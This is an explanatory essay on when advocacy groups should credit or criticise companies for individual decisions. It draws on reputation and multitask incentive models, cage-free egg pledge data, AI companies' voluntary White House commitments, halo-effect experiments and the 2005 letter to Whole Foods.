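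People who run advocacy groups for a living have more practice and much more to lose, and they may be harder on a company with a good record. Amer and Bonardi (2023), in *Firms, activist attacks, and the forward-looking management of reputational risks*, note that responsible conduct can make a company more visible and so a more attractive target. The experiment is evidence of a tendency that advocates should watch for in themselves, but it is weaker evidence of how often that tendency affects real campaigns.

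### Why a better reputation can lead to less effort

The bidding ends when the group chooses a company, but in reality the winner keeps some of the good reputation it has gained, which changes what it has to gain from further effort. Abito, Besanko and Diermeier argue in *Corporate Reputation and Social Activism* (2019) that as a company's reputation grows, the company tends to do less of the voluntary work that earned it. If each improvement in reputation is worth less than the one before, a company that already has a good name has little reason to work for a better one, even if its managers have not become complacent.

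A simple version of the argument treats reputation as a ladder. The company chooses an effort *e*, which is its chance of climbing one rung by the next period. A higher rung brings more profit, because customers, recruits and business partners prefer a company they think well of. Effort costs the company ½*ce*², where a larger *c* means that the work is more expensive, and the squared term makes each additional bit of effort cost more than the last. Let *G* be the extra profit from the next rung and *d* the value today of one unit of next period's profit. The company then chooses *e* to make *dGe* − ½*ce*² as large as possible, and the answer is

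*e* = *dG*/*c*.

How hard the company works depends only on the value of the next rung, even if the rungs it has already climbed are very profitable.

Suppose *d* is 0.9 and *c* is 9, so effort is one-tenth of *G*. The table gives the company's effort at three levels of reputation under different assumptions about how much each rung is worth.

| Reputation now | Each rung worth less than the last | Each rung worth more than the last | Value rises, then falls |
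|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% (next rung worth 5) | 10% (worth 1) | 10% (worth 1) |
| Middle | 30% (worth 3) | 30% (worth 3) | 50% (worth 5) |
| High | 10% (worth 1) | 50% (worth 5) | 30% (worth 3) |

Suppose an advocate's praise lifts a company's reputation from the low level to the middle one without any new work by the company. If each step up is worth less than the last, the company's effort falls from 50 to 30 percent. If each step is worth more, its effort rises from 10 to 30 percent. In the second case, Abito and colleagues conclude, an advocate who cares only about the work would want to help the company build its reputation.

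Criticism has the opposite effect. Suppose a campaign has an even chance of knocking a middle-level company down one level. Successful effort then raises the company a level if the campaign fails and keeps it at the middle level if the campaign succeeds. When each higher level adds less value than the one before, moving up is worth 3 and avoiding the drop is worth 5. Successful effort is therefore worth 4 on average, and the company's effort rises from 30 to 40 percent. When each higher level adds more value, moving up is still worth 3 but avoiding the drop is worth only 1, so effort falls to 20 percent and the campaign makes the company less responsible.

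So the case for praise or criticism depends on how the value of extra reputation changes as a company gains more of it, which Abito and colleagues assume and do not measure. They find it plausible that this value diminishes. They also consider a curve like the one in the last column of the table, where a company must reach some threshold before a good reputation starts to benefit it. If that curve is right, advocates should help a little-known company that has begun to behave well and press a famous one that already benefits from its reputation.

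Advocates can still have good reason to credit a company whose returns diminish. The company at the low level makes an effort only because it expects people to notice and think better of it. If nobody ever gave credit for methane repairs, *G* would be zero and so would the effort. The danger is raising the company's standing further than its work has earned. A general endorsement is more likely to do that than credit for one decision, because it also improves the company's standing on matters where it has done nothing.

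Coasting is also possible only when the work is ongoing. An oil company can inspect its wells less often next year, but once McDonald's had replaced its foam boxes, it had no further work on foam to cut back. Abito and colleagues think their approach extends to campaigns over a single problem, except that the contest can end when the company solves it.

The model also assumes that reputation is the public's general attitude to the company, not an informed estimate of something hidden, such as how much methane its wells leak. Praise can therefore raise the company's reputation whether or not the praise is accurate. If the public checked praise carefully, undeserved praise would raise the company's reputation less and so do less to weaken its later effort.

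Harsh pressure can also reduce a company's effort to protect its reputation. *Corporate Reputational Dynamics, Private Regulation, and Activist Pressure* (Abito, Besanko and Diermeier, 2016) separates criticism, which does modest damage that a company can work to offset, from confrontation, which can set off a crisis. The threat of a crisis can reduce effort because the company expects to gain less from its work if its reputation may collapse anyway.

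### What a narrow reward can divert

Crediting a single decision avoids some of the trouble with favoritism and undeserved reputation, but it creates another problem because outsiders can observe how well a company performs some of its duties far better than others.

Holmstrom and Milgrom studied this problem for employers in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on students' test scores. The teacher will spend more time on the skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and other things the test doesn't measure. The bonus may raise test scores and still leave the students worse off.

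The oil company's engineers are in a similar position. Let *a* be their effort on methane leaks, which outsiders can measure with instruments, and *b* their effort on maintaining the safety valves that prevent blowouts, which outsiders rarely see. The company gains pA for each unit of effort on leaks and pB for each unit on valves. An advocate's praise adds to pA. The gain from maintaining the valves comes from elsewhere, such as insurance premiums and the managers' own wish to avoid an accident. A simplified version of the model, without the uncertainty about pay that Holmstrom and Milgrom include, gives the company a payoff of

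pA·*a* + pB·*b* − ½(*a*² + *b*² + *ab*).

Because of the squared terms, each additional unit of either kind of work costs more than the last. The term *ab* makes each kind of work more expensive when the company does more of the other, as happens when the same engineers do both.

The company increases each effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. For leaks this means pA = *a* + *b*/2, and for valves it means pB = *b* + *a*/2. Solving the two equations together gives

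*a* = (4pA − 2pB)/3 and *b* = (4pB − 2pA)/3.

If both rewards are 3, effort on each task is 2. If advocates' praise for the leak repairs raises pA to 4, effort on leaks rises to 3.33 and effort on valves falls to 1.33, even though the reward for maintaining the valves hasn't changed. If pA reaches 6, the company stops maintaining the valves.

Each additional unit of reward for repairs adds 1.33 units of effort on leaks and takes away 0.67 units from the valves. The reward does good on balance unless a unit of work on the valves is worth more than twice as much as a unit of work on leaks. Valve work might be worth that much if there is a small risk of a very large oil spill. An advocate looking only at leaks would count each increase in the reward as a success even then.

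The result depends entirely on the term *ab*. Without it, each effort would equal its own reward, and raising pA from 3 to 4 would leave the effort on valves at 3. A company that hires a separate contractor to fix leaks is roughly in this situation. If the two kinds of work help each other, because a crew looking for leaks also finds worn valves, the sign of the term reverses. Both efforts then start at 6, and the higher reward raises the effort on leaks to 7.33 and on valves to 6.67.

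The most obvious remedy is to reward both tasks. If pA and pB both rise to 4, both efforts rise to 2.67. But this requires some way of observing the valves. An employer that can observe only one task may do best to reward it weakly, and Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. Similarly, an advocate could praise the repairs modestly and avoid offering a prize so large that the company would reorganize itself to win it.

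Employers can also give the measurable work and the unmeasurable work to different people. Advocates can't redesign a company's jobs, but they can demand a similar separation, such as a repair crew with its own staff and budget.

The same equations apply when *b* is something the advocate wants less of, such as drilling in new fields. If repairs and drilling compete for the same engineers, a higher reward for repairs leads the company to do more of them and cuts drilling from 2 to 1.33. The diversion that was a danger in the valve example is an extra benefit here.

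The result is reversed if a regulator gives drilling permits only to companies with few leaks, because repairs and drilling then each make the other more worthwhile for the company. The higher reward raises repairs from 6 to 7.33 and drilling from 6 to 6.67, which is one extra unit of drilling for every two extra units of repairs. An opponent of the new fields should still reward the repairs if a unit of drilling does less than twice as much harm as a unit of repairs prevents, and should not if it does more.

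## Which decisions deserve credit

The oil company's methane repairs have been an easy case so far because everyone knew that the company had made them and that they did some good. Advocates usually know less when a company announces a decision and they have to judge whether it deserves a reward.

A decision deserves more credit if the company gave something up to make it, if it would probably not have happened anyway, if outsiders can check it, and if the company has acted and not just promised to. Few decisions meet all four criteria, and the criteria sometimes conflict.

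### What a costly decision reveals

A *costly decision* gives up money, speed or political favor, and a company indifferent to the issue probably wouldn't make it. The size of the sacrifice matters less than how rarely an indifferent company would make it. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why.

Suppose an advocate thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company puts safety first even when that hurts its business. The company then turns down a lucrative contract on safety grounds. The advocate believes a safety-first company would refuse such a contract 60 percent of the time, and any other company 10 percent of the time. Out of 100 companies of each kind, 60 safety-first companies and 10 others would refuse. Since 60 of the 70 that refuse put safety first, the advocate's estimate should rise from 50 to 86 percent.

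If the company had only signed a pledge to take safety seriously, the advocate would have learned much less. Perhaps 95 of 100 committed companies would sign, but so would 80 of 100 others. A signature would then raise the estimated chance that the company is committed only to 95 out of 175, or 54 percent. The advocate would learn more from a refusal, because only 5 committed companies and 20 others would refuse, which puts the estimate at 20 percent.

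An advocate's conclusion also depends on their initial estimate. Someone who gave the company only a 10 percent chance of being committed should raise that to 40 percent after the refusal. Two advocates can therefore interpret the same decision correctly and still disagree about the company.

An expensive decision may also have hidden benefits. If refusing the contract wins good press and helps the company recruit, perhaps 40 percent of indifferent companies would also refuse, and the advocate's estimate should rise only to 60 percent. Egg farming is similar. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review of evidence for animal advocates, puts the extra cost of cage-free housing at 8 to 19 percent or more for American producers, but also cites a finding that higher prices make up for it. A farmer who switches for the higher price has shown little about his concern for hens, but advocates can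 still welcome the hens' release from cages without drawing any conclusion about him.

A company can be sincere and still have the wrong strategy. Suppose the oil company's managers believe that gas from the new fields will replace coal and reduce emissions. They would pay for the methane repairs whether or not that belief is correct. An advocate who thought the drilling had a 20 percent chance of helping the climate should therefore think the same after the repairs, though the repairs might count slightly in favor of the strategy if managers who are careful about leaks are also careful about forecasts. But sincerity can make a mistaken strategy more dangerous, because other people trust sincere managers more.

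### Whether it would have happened anyway

In 2025 the hotel group IHG counted 99.2 percent of its American hotels as "aligned" with its commitment to cage-free eggs. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from animal advocates, these included some hotels in places that regulate eggs and some that served no eggs. The hotels in regulated places may only have obeyed the law, and those that served no eggs had nothing to change. In Greater China, IHG reported that 0 percent of its hotels were aligned.

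Hilton's figures are better evidence of a choice. The company reported that its managed hotels bought only cage-free eggs in the Philippines and more than 95 percent cage-free in Malaysia and Thailand. None of the ten companies the advocates were pressing, including IHG, had confirmed meeting its goal in Asia.

A company that acts shortly before an expected law is harder to judge. The European Commission has said it will propose a ban on cages for laying hens, and Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked* describes such plans as an extra incentive for companies to change early. A company that goes cage-free three years before a ban deserves credit only for those three years, because the ban would have forced it to change after that.

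Evidence suggests, but does not prove, that egg pledges in general have made a difference. Faunalytics cites a study of 44 countries over 13 years in which each new pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens kept cage-free, after accounting for legislation. But companies may have pledged where farmers were already converting. Faunalytics also describes a 2018 analysis in which Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, found that many large companies made pledges right after campaigns targeted them, and that new pledges stopped when campaigns paused.

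A company that gives in to a campaign makes a decision it would not have made otherwise, but that decision is little evidence of what the company believes. Advocates should still reward the decision by ending the campaign, but they shouldn't claim that the company now shares their views.

### What outsiders can check

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scores each company using evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent.

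The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero could mean that a company had done nothing or that it kept its defenses secret, which may be sensible when the aim is to stop thieves from copying the weights. Some of the companies also did little model-building of their own.

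High scores also have a weakness, because a company could earn a point through its own documents without anyone checking the practice they described. Wang and colleagues point out that the commitments included no way to monitor whether companies kept them.

Advocates who can't see a company's security have no basis for praising it or accusing the company of neglect. But ignoring security would be a mistake, because companies would then put their effort into work that outsiders can see. It is better to ask the company to admit an independent auditor, who can publish a verdict without revealing the defenses. Outsiders can easily check whether the company has let the auditor in, so advocates can credit that decision at once.

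### What became of the promises

More than 1,000 corporate pledges to use only cage-free eggs, about 40 percent of all such pledges, had a 2025 deadline. They are an unusually large test of how reliably companies keep their promises.

In August 2025, shortly before that deadline, the campaign group The Humane League announced in Sarfas's *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* that companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the pledges due by 2024. By February 2026, companies had fulfilled only 64 percent of pledges due in 2025 or earlier, according to figures Faunalytics took from the tracking website Chicken Watch. That total includes the older pledges, which companies had mostly kept, so the rate for pledges due in 2025 must have been lower than 64 percent.

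A different sample shows a similar pattern. According to Footprint, the latest EggTrack report from the charity Compassion in World Farming found that companies had fulfilled 48 percent of 415 pledges due in 2025. Of the report's 852 pledges, companies had postponed 61, removed the deadline from 29 and withdrawn 50.

The same report gives a much more favorable figure, an average of 85 percent progress toward cage-free eggs. Both can be right, because a company that buys 95 percent of its eggs cage-free has made great progress but still hasn't kept its promise. Neither figure measures how many hens benefited, since a count of pledges counts a small restaurant chain the same as a giant retailer.

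Companies kept far fewer of their promises about chickens raised for meat. The Better Chicken Commitment requires more space, better housing, humane slaughter, slower-growing breeds and outside verification. Faunalytics reports that companies had fulfilled only 6 percent of these pledges due by 2025, and that 76 percent of those companies had published nothing about their progress. Cost explains part of the gap between 64 and 6 percent, since producers particularly resist the slower-growing breeds, but the campaign is also newer and demands several changes at once.

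Some companies narrowed their promises. Unilever said it would end its global commitment to cage-free eggs. It reported using only cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania, for 2023, was 7 percent. Kraft Heinz's September 2026 policy covers North America and Europe. Elsewhere, the company will "continue to monitor the availability and affordability of cage-free eggs", LiveNews.co.nz reported.

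Egg pledges at least have advocates watching them. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They found that 88 had missed their targets, and they could find no published outcome for another 320. The press covered only three of the 88 failures. Missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, the tone of press coverage or environmental ratings, although the media and rating agencies had treated new targets as good news.

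If advocates give a company all the credit when it announces a decision, it has little reason to carry the decision out. Suppose methane repairs cost a company 8 and an advocate's praise is worth 10 to it. If it gets all the praise for promising the repairs, it ends up 2 better off if it makes them and 10 better off if it doesn't. If it gets 1 for the promise and 9 after an inspector confirms the work, it ends up 2 better off if it makes the repairs and 1 better off if it doesn't. Advocates can therefore acknowledge a promise when a company makes it and save most of the praise until the work is confirmed.

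Some promises are closer to actions because the company gives up some control by making them. Microsoft did this when it signed a neutrality agreement with the Communications Workers of America that let an arbitrator rule on disputes. A company gives up much less when it makes a public pledge that no one can enforce.

### Reformative hypocrisy

A company may call for rules against something it is doing. For example, a frontier AI developer might say that nobody should build highly capable AI without regulation, but build it anyway while asking governments to regulate it. Critics often call this hypocrisy. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that people should reward one form of hypocrisy, which he called reformative hypocrisy.

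A reformative hypocrite openly builds the technology and sincerely works to get it regulated. Critch thinks this can do more good than avoiding hypocrisy by not building at all, because the company can spend some of what it earns from the technology on getting regulation passed. He contrasts it with three worse kinds of hypocrite. An erosive hypocrite says regulation should exist but dismisses it as hopeless and builds anyway, which weakens support for regulation. One kind of dishonest hypocrite says nobody should build the technology while secretly building it. Another builds openly and calls for regulation but covertly works to defeat it.

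If critics attack every inconsistency equally, the easiest way for a company to avoid the criticism is to stop asking for regulation. The company would then be consistent, but regulation would lose a supporter.

But a company's lobbying may fail, and in the meantime the company is still building the technology and may start a race with its rivals. Its income may also change which rules it wants. A large company can sincerely favor regulation that costs it little and keeps smaller competitors out. An advocate who believes that developing the technology does more harm than the lobbying can prevent should credit the lobbying and still oppose the development.

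It is also hard to tell real support from feigned support, because sincere companies and pretenders make the same speeches. Their conduct is more likely to differ when a particular bill would bind them and has a chance of passing. Suppose a sincere company would back such a bill 60 percent of the time and a pretender 10 percent. If we start with an even chance that a company is sincere, its support for the bill raises that chance to 86 percent, the same as for the refused contract. Opposition to one bill lowers it to 31 percent, which is far from proof of insincerity, since a sincere company may think the bill badly drafted. Opposition to three bills in a row lowers it to about 8 percent, provided that the decisions are independent and the company isn't repeating one reasonable objection.

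Blame can help keep companies honest when they claim to support regulation. Suppose a reputation for wanting regulation is worth 10 to a company, and a company that only pretends to want it has a 20 percent chance of being exposed for covert lobbying. The pretender still gains unless the penalty for exposure is more than 50. With a penalty above that level, only sincere companies gain by claiming to support regulation, so advocates can learn from the claim, which they can't do when pretenders make it too. If disclosure rules raised the chance of exposure to 40 percent, a penalty above 25 would be enough.

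This works only if the penalty falls on companies that merely pretend to want regulation. A company that openly builds what it wants regulated has not hidden its conduct, and in experiments by the psychologist Jillian Jordan and colleagues, people judged hypocrites who admitted their failings much less harshly than those who did not. This openness doesn't prove that the company wants regulation, however. Critics who want honest signals should therefore save their harshest blame for secret efforts to defeat the rules.

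### Praise from an unlikely source

The weight of praise also depends on who gives it. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Knight and Chiang (2008) measured this with newspaper endorsements in the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. They used daily surveys covering 32,014 people to compare the voting intentions of each newspaper's readers before and after it endorsed a candidate.

In their model, a newspaper has imperfect information about which candidate is better. It endorses the Democrat if that information is favorable enough to pass a threshold *t*, which is low for a left-leaning newspaper and high for a right-leaning one. Readers know the newspaper's leaning, so they learn only that the information passed that threshold. An endorsement of the Democrat then shifts their view in proportion to

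φ(*t*) / (1 − Φ(*t*)),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *t* and Φ is the share of the curve below *t*. The denominator is the chance that the newspaper endorses the Democrat, so the shift is larger when the endorsement is less likely.

The researchers estimated those chances from each newspaper's owner and its readers' earlier preferences. For 2000, they put the chance of endorsing the Democrat, Al Gore, at 90 percent for *The New York Times*, 54 percent for *The Washington Post* and 17 percent for *The Dallas Morning News*. Under the formula, an endorsement of Gore would have a weight of about 0.2 from the *Times*, 0.7 from the *Post* and 1.5 from the *Morning News*. The *Morning News* endorsed George W. Bush, as expected.

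Knight and Chiang estimated that the predictable endorsements in New York and Dallas each won over less than 1 percent of readers, while surprising ones in *The Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* won over about 3 percent. The pattern held in several checks but was not statistically significant when they estimated a newspaper's leaning from the views of everyone in its area instead of its own readers.

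The same reasoning applies to regulators and investors who hear a company praised, though they differ from voters. Suppose a decision has an even chance of being good, and an industry association praises 90 percent of good decisions and 60 percent of bad ones. The association's praise raises the chance that the decision is good to only 60 percent. Praise from a strict environmental group, which praises 30 percent of good decisions and 2 percent of bad ones, would raise it to 94 percent.

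The group has to know the subject, since surprising praise from someone who has never studied methane leaks is weak evidence about leak repairs. It also must have no other reason to change its tone, such as the Sierra Club's share of the proceeds from Clorox's cleaners.

A critic's praise can lose this value if the critic becomes less careful. If the strict group started praising 20 percent of bad decisions, its praise would raise the chance only to 60 percent, the same as the industry association's. Conversely, if a group condemns everything a company does, its audience learns nothing about a particular decision from that condemnation.

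## Whether audiences separate the decision from the company

Even when a decision deserves credit, people may take the praise to mean more than the advocate intended. Critics of selective praise argue that people who learn of one good act think better of the whole company, even if the advocate adds a disclaimer such as "we still oppose the new fields". They also argue that this better standing helps the company do what the advocate opposes, for instance by making officials readier to approve drilling. If all this is true, praise for the methane repairs partly works as an endorsement of the oil company.

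The harm depends on all three claims being true. Praise would do little damage if a good disclaimer stopped most of the generalizing, or if a better reputation made no difference to drilling permits.

### How far one good deed spreads

Psychologists call this generalizing a *halo effect*, the tendency to judge a person or company favorably on unrelated qualities after learning one good thing about them. *Consumer Perceptions of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Smith, Read and López-Rodríguez, 2010) tested how far the effect extends. In the first study, 165 undergraduates in France read about an invented printer company. Some also read about one good initiative, such as a program to recycle ink cartridges, and all then judged how likely the company was to behave well in other ways.

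Each initiative raised the company's ratings in its own area. Students who read about the recycling, for example, gave the company higher marks on other environmental questions. But only one initiative, free child care at the company's factories, also raised ratings in other areas.

The second study used 520 students and twelve more ambitious initiatives. In one, a fast-food chain served salad and fruit unless customers asked for fries. The researchers made 36 comparisons between areas, and in 34 of them the students who had read about an initiative gave higher ratings than a control group that hadn't. Only eight of these differences were statistically significant on their own, and six of the eight concerned how the company treated its local community. The overall pattern is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all 36 comparisons used the same control group. If that group happened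 to give low ratings, it would have tilted every comparison the same way.

The halo effect is therefore clearest within a single area. This is awkward for the oil company's opponents, because methane leaks and new drilling are both environmental matters.

A company's good deed can even change how people think its product tastes. Chernev and Blair (2015), in *Doing Well by Doing Good*, gave 56 people on an executive course the same red wine and told half of them that the winery gave 10 percent of its sales revenue to the American Heart Association. Those people rated the wine 5.07 out of 9 on average, compared with 4.36 for the others. Hearing about the donation had a large effect on people who knew little about wine and none on those who knew a lot.

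Some of this generalizing may be reasonable. Smith and colleagues point out that a company that takes care over its environmental impact may also be more likely to treat its employees well, in which case people are wrong only if they exaggerate the connection. The experiments also measured how people fill gaps in their knowledge, since participants read nothing bad about the company. Someone who has just read about the new oil fields already knows that the company is drilling.

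Companies with better social responsibility ratings have tended to receive lower penalties for bribery, even though prosecutors knew about the wrongdoing. *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019) covers 131 cases from 1989 to 2016 in which American companies faced penalties for bribing foreign officials. Nearly all ended in negotiated settlements, and the average penalty was about $22 million. After allowing for the revenue that the bribes had brought in, one extra point on a commercial rating of social responsibility was associated with a penalty 30 percent lower, or $6.6 million. A company can gain a point by improving on one of about 60 items.

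Well-rated companies might have committed less serious bribery, so the researchers predicted each company's rating from the amount of law in its home state. They reasoned that more law encourages better conduct at home but does not affect bribes paid by foreign subsidiaries. This method gave a much larger reduction, 65 percent or $14.3 million.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Companies in states with more law may differ in other ways, such as the skill of their lawyers, and the researchers had to estimate the bribe revenue in more than a third of the cases. An earlier version, *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015), put the reduction at only $2 million. But all the estimates point in the same direction, and they suggest that knowing about a company's misconduct does not remove the halo. The prosecutors may have accepted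 less because they expected a jury to go easy on a company with a good name, not because they were fooled themselves.

### What a disclaimer can do

A disclaimer can fail because people don't notice it, which is a risk with a footnote like the one Clorox used to deny that the Sierra Club's logo was an endorsement. It can also fail because people read it and think better of the company anyway.

None of these halo experiments tested an advocacy group's statement praising one decision while opposing the company's strategy. The closest evidence comes from two experiments in which Chernev and Blair varied what people thought about a company's motives.

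In one of them, 236 people judged before-and-after photographs of a hair-loss treatment. Among those who had first thought about companies that give to charity because it is right, learning that the manufacturer gave away 20 percent of its revenue raised the rating of the hair growth from 4.70 to 5.08 out of 7. The donations made no significant difference to the ratings of people who had first thought about companies that give for publicity.

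In one study, 194 people judged a tooth-whitening product whose manufacturer gave money to UNICEF. The donations raised the product's rating from 3.32 to 4.06 out of 7 when people learned about them from an independent news organization, but not when they learned about them from the company's own advertisement.

This is a problem for advocates because their praise, coming from an independent source, probably creates a stronger halo than the same claim would in an advertisement, and the company has every reason to quote it. Sen and Bhattacharya (2001), in *Does Doing Good Always Lead to Doing Better?*, found that a company's good works can also make people less willing to buy from it.

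The hair-loss experiment also suggests that advocates can limit the halo by mentioning what the company gains. For example, an advocate could point out that the oil company can sell the gas it stops leaking. But this would make the praise worth less to the company, and it would be unfair if the repairs cost more than the gas was worth.

In 1999 the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe pooled the results of many experiments and found that messages that raised an opposing argument and answered it were more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that raised it without answering it were less persuasive. So a group that mentions the repairs while opposing the new fields should explain why the repairs don't change its view, for instance because the new fields will release far more greenhouse gas than the repairs prevent. That should keep its case against the drilling persuasive, although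 it may not stop people from liking the company more.

### Whether better standing helps the strategy

A good reputation can help a company hire. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes an experiment in which the economists Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a real data-collection company and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. Telling people that the work would benefit underprivileged children raised interest in the jobs by 26 percent, while offering $15 an hour instead of $11 raised it by 33 percent. But these applicants were responding to the purpose of the job itself, so credit for methane repairs would probably do less to attract engineers to a drilling project.

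The evidence on regulation is more troubling. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programs by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter environmental regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined the program. Since even activists were affected, advocates should be wary of their own reactions as well as the public's.

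The damage this does depends on how likely a law already was. Suppose a law would cut emissions by 10 units and has a 50 percent chance of passing, so the expected cut is 5 units. A voluntary program would cut 2 units if the law failed and add nothing if it passed. If the program lowers the law's chances to 20 percent, the expected cut falls to 3.6 units, which is worse than having no program. If it lowers them only to 40 percent, the expected cut rises to 5.2 units. The program breaks even if the law's chances fall to 37.5 percent.

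Malhotra and colleagues studied the effect of voluntary programs, not the effect of praising them. A company can publicize its own program, so advocates can't prevent this effect by keeping quiet. They may do better to credit the program and say in the same statement that a law is still necessary.

Advocates should also be careful about ending a campaign in return for a voluntary measure. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a company that might be regulated. The company restrains itself to avoid public rules, while activists continue a boycott to make those rules more likely. Calling off the boycott could therefore reduce the chance of regulation.

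Another worry is *moral licensing*, in which people behave worse after a good deed because they feel it has earned them permission. List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 1,500 workers and found that 24 percent more of them shirked when the employer did good works. In an earlier version, as Chicago Booth describes it, online workers received part of their pay in advance for transcribing images. They could cheat by keeping the money without finishing the job, or by reporting images as unreadable. When the employer said it was donating to UNICEF "on behalf of the workers", the number of cheaters rose by 30 percent.

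Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, found the opposite. They hired online workers to make market research calls and secretly owned the phone numbers, so they knew which calls the workers had made. Workers who learned of their employer's good works misreported an average of 0.65 fewer calls out of five. Signing an honor code had a similar effect. Burbano and Chiles also point out that in the 2017 version of List and Momeni's paper, the main results were significant only when the donation was made on behalf of the workers.

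That detail may explain the disagreement. People who feel they have personally done good may allow themselves to cheat, while people who think their employer is good may feel worse about cheating it. Both experiments studied temporary workers doing small tasks, so they are weak evidence about whether an oil executive would drill more after an environmental group praised the company's repairs. A more plausible danger is that a company makes less effort as its reputation grows, which can happen without anyone feeling licensed to misbehave.

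### The letter to Whole Foods

In December 2003 Whole Foods Market, an American grocery chain, began developing stricter standards for the treatment of the animals whose meat it sold. The company said several animal groups helped, including People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) and the Humane Society of the United States. It planned to finish standards for every species by 2008.

On January 24, 2005, the philosopher Peter Singer, author of *Animal Liberation*, wrote to the company's chief executive, John Mackey, on behalf of 17 animal organizations. Humane Myth, a website critical of the letter, reproduces its text. In two sentences, the groups expressed "appreciation and support for the pioneering initiative" of setting the standards, and said they hoped and expected it would improve the lives of millions of animals. They did not mention that some of them helped develop the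 standards, or that many of them opposed eating meat at all.

Whole Foods kept the letter on its website for nearly three years and displayed it at checkouts. The company also announced that it would give more than $550,000 to a new foundation to help farmers treat animals better, as Miller (2005) reported in the trade publication *Supermarket News*. Whole Foods planned to set aside 5 percent of one day's sales for the foundation. That day another group, Friends of Animals, handed out leaflets at five stores urging people not to shop there. Its spokesman said some shoppers turned around and left.

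The law professor Gary Francione, who argues that people should not use animals at all, became the letter's most persistent critic. On his website, Abolitionist Approach, he wrote that such reforms mainly make the public more comfortable about exploiting animals. He argued that Whole Foods would hardly invest in its welfare program if it expected the program to destroy its meat sales. In *The Consequences of New Welfarism*, he described hearing a shopper tell an employee how happy she was to be able to buy meat produced "humanely". He asked what she was supposed to think when Singer and the largest animal groups supported the program. In *An Open Request to PETA, Farm Sanctuary, HSUS, Viva!, and Others* (2015), he called on the signers to say publicly that the letter was an error.

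*An Open Letter to Peter Singer* (Stanescu, 2016) quotes an interview in which Singer was asked whether his letter endorsed the company's use of the word "compassion" for killing animals and packaging their bodies. He did not claim that people had misread the letter, and answered, "I think it is that. I don't deny that."

Defenders of such praise argue that it works. In a reply to Francione published by Animal Charity Evaluators, an experienced advocate wrote that encouraging people who take partial steps had achieved much more than telling them they were still part of the problem. Singer later noted in The New York Review of Books that the European Union had outlawed three extreme forms of confinement for calves, sows and hens, mainly because of strong public support. Concern about how farmers treat animals can therefore lead to laws as well as make shoppers feel comfortable about what they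 buy, though the bans aren't evidence that praising a grocer helped.

The dispute depends partly on what the shoppers would otherwise have done. Suppose Whole Foods meat involves 80 units of suffering for every 100 in ordinary meat. A customer who switches from another grocer then prevents 20 units, and a customer who would otherwise have given up meat adds 80. If the letter attracted both kinds of customer, it reduced suffering as long as fewer than one in five of them would otherwise have given up meat. We can't estimate that proportion from one overheard shopper. Francione would also reject the calculation, since he thinks using animals is wrong even if they suffer less.

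The calculation also holds only if the standards changed something. Humane Myth states that several years after the letter, the company had not put any of them into practice in the United States. If so, the standards had not yet prevented any suffering, and every customer whom the letter kept from giving up meat was a loss. The groups would have avoided much of this risk by waiting until the company put the standards into practice.

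Some of the groups that signed later criticized the company. *Then and Now* (Melton, 2016) reports that PETA investigated a Whole Foods pig supplier in 2015 and found animals crammed into sheds on concrete floors. In January 2016, three of the original signatories joined a new letter telling the company to stop marketing animal farming as humane. But past support can make later criticism look like betrayal. When Mercy for Animals, another signatory, later campaigned over chicken breeding, Whole Foods called it "disappointing" that the group would target a company "clearly committed to this work".

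### When criticism teaches companies to keep quiet

Mackey asked Friends of Animals why it didn't go after conventional grocers, whose meat came from much crueler farms. The group had already answered in its leaflet that other grocers sold meat without "purposefully pretending" that buying it could make someone an animal advocate. The objection to misleading advertising is fair, but a grocer could have concluded, unfortunately, that the way to avoid such leaflets was to improve nothing and claim nothing.

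In a 2011 article, the economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell modeled greenwash, which they define as publicizing good environmental results while hiding bad ones. In their model, an activist group may audit a company and punish it for leaving out the bad results. This can make the company more open, but under some conditions it makes the company disclose less. A company that doesn't fully know its own environmental effects is especially likely to disclose less, because it can't give a complete account and may be punished for a partial one.

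Suppose announcing the methane repairs would bring the oil company a benefit of 5, and an accusation of greenwash would do it 20 in harm. If the company sees a 30 percent chance of an accusation, the expected harm is 6 and it says nothing. If critics attack only misleading claims, and the chance that an accurate claim draws an accusation falls to 10 percent, the expected harm is 2 and the company makes the announcement.

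Companies sometimes hide good news. In the 2018 article *Strategic Silence*, Chad Carlos and Ben Lewis studied companies that had earned a place in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of companies with high environmental and social ratings. Some chose not to publicize it, which the researchers attribute to fear of seeming hypocritical. The economist Stephan Meier, quoted by Chicago Booth, offers another possible reason, saying that many companies wisely keep their good works low key because people distrust good works that look like marketing.

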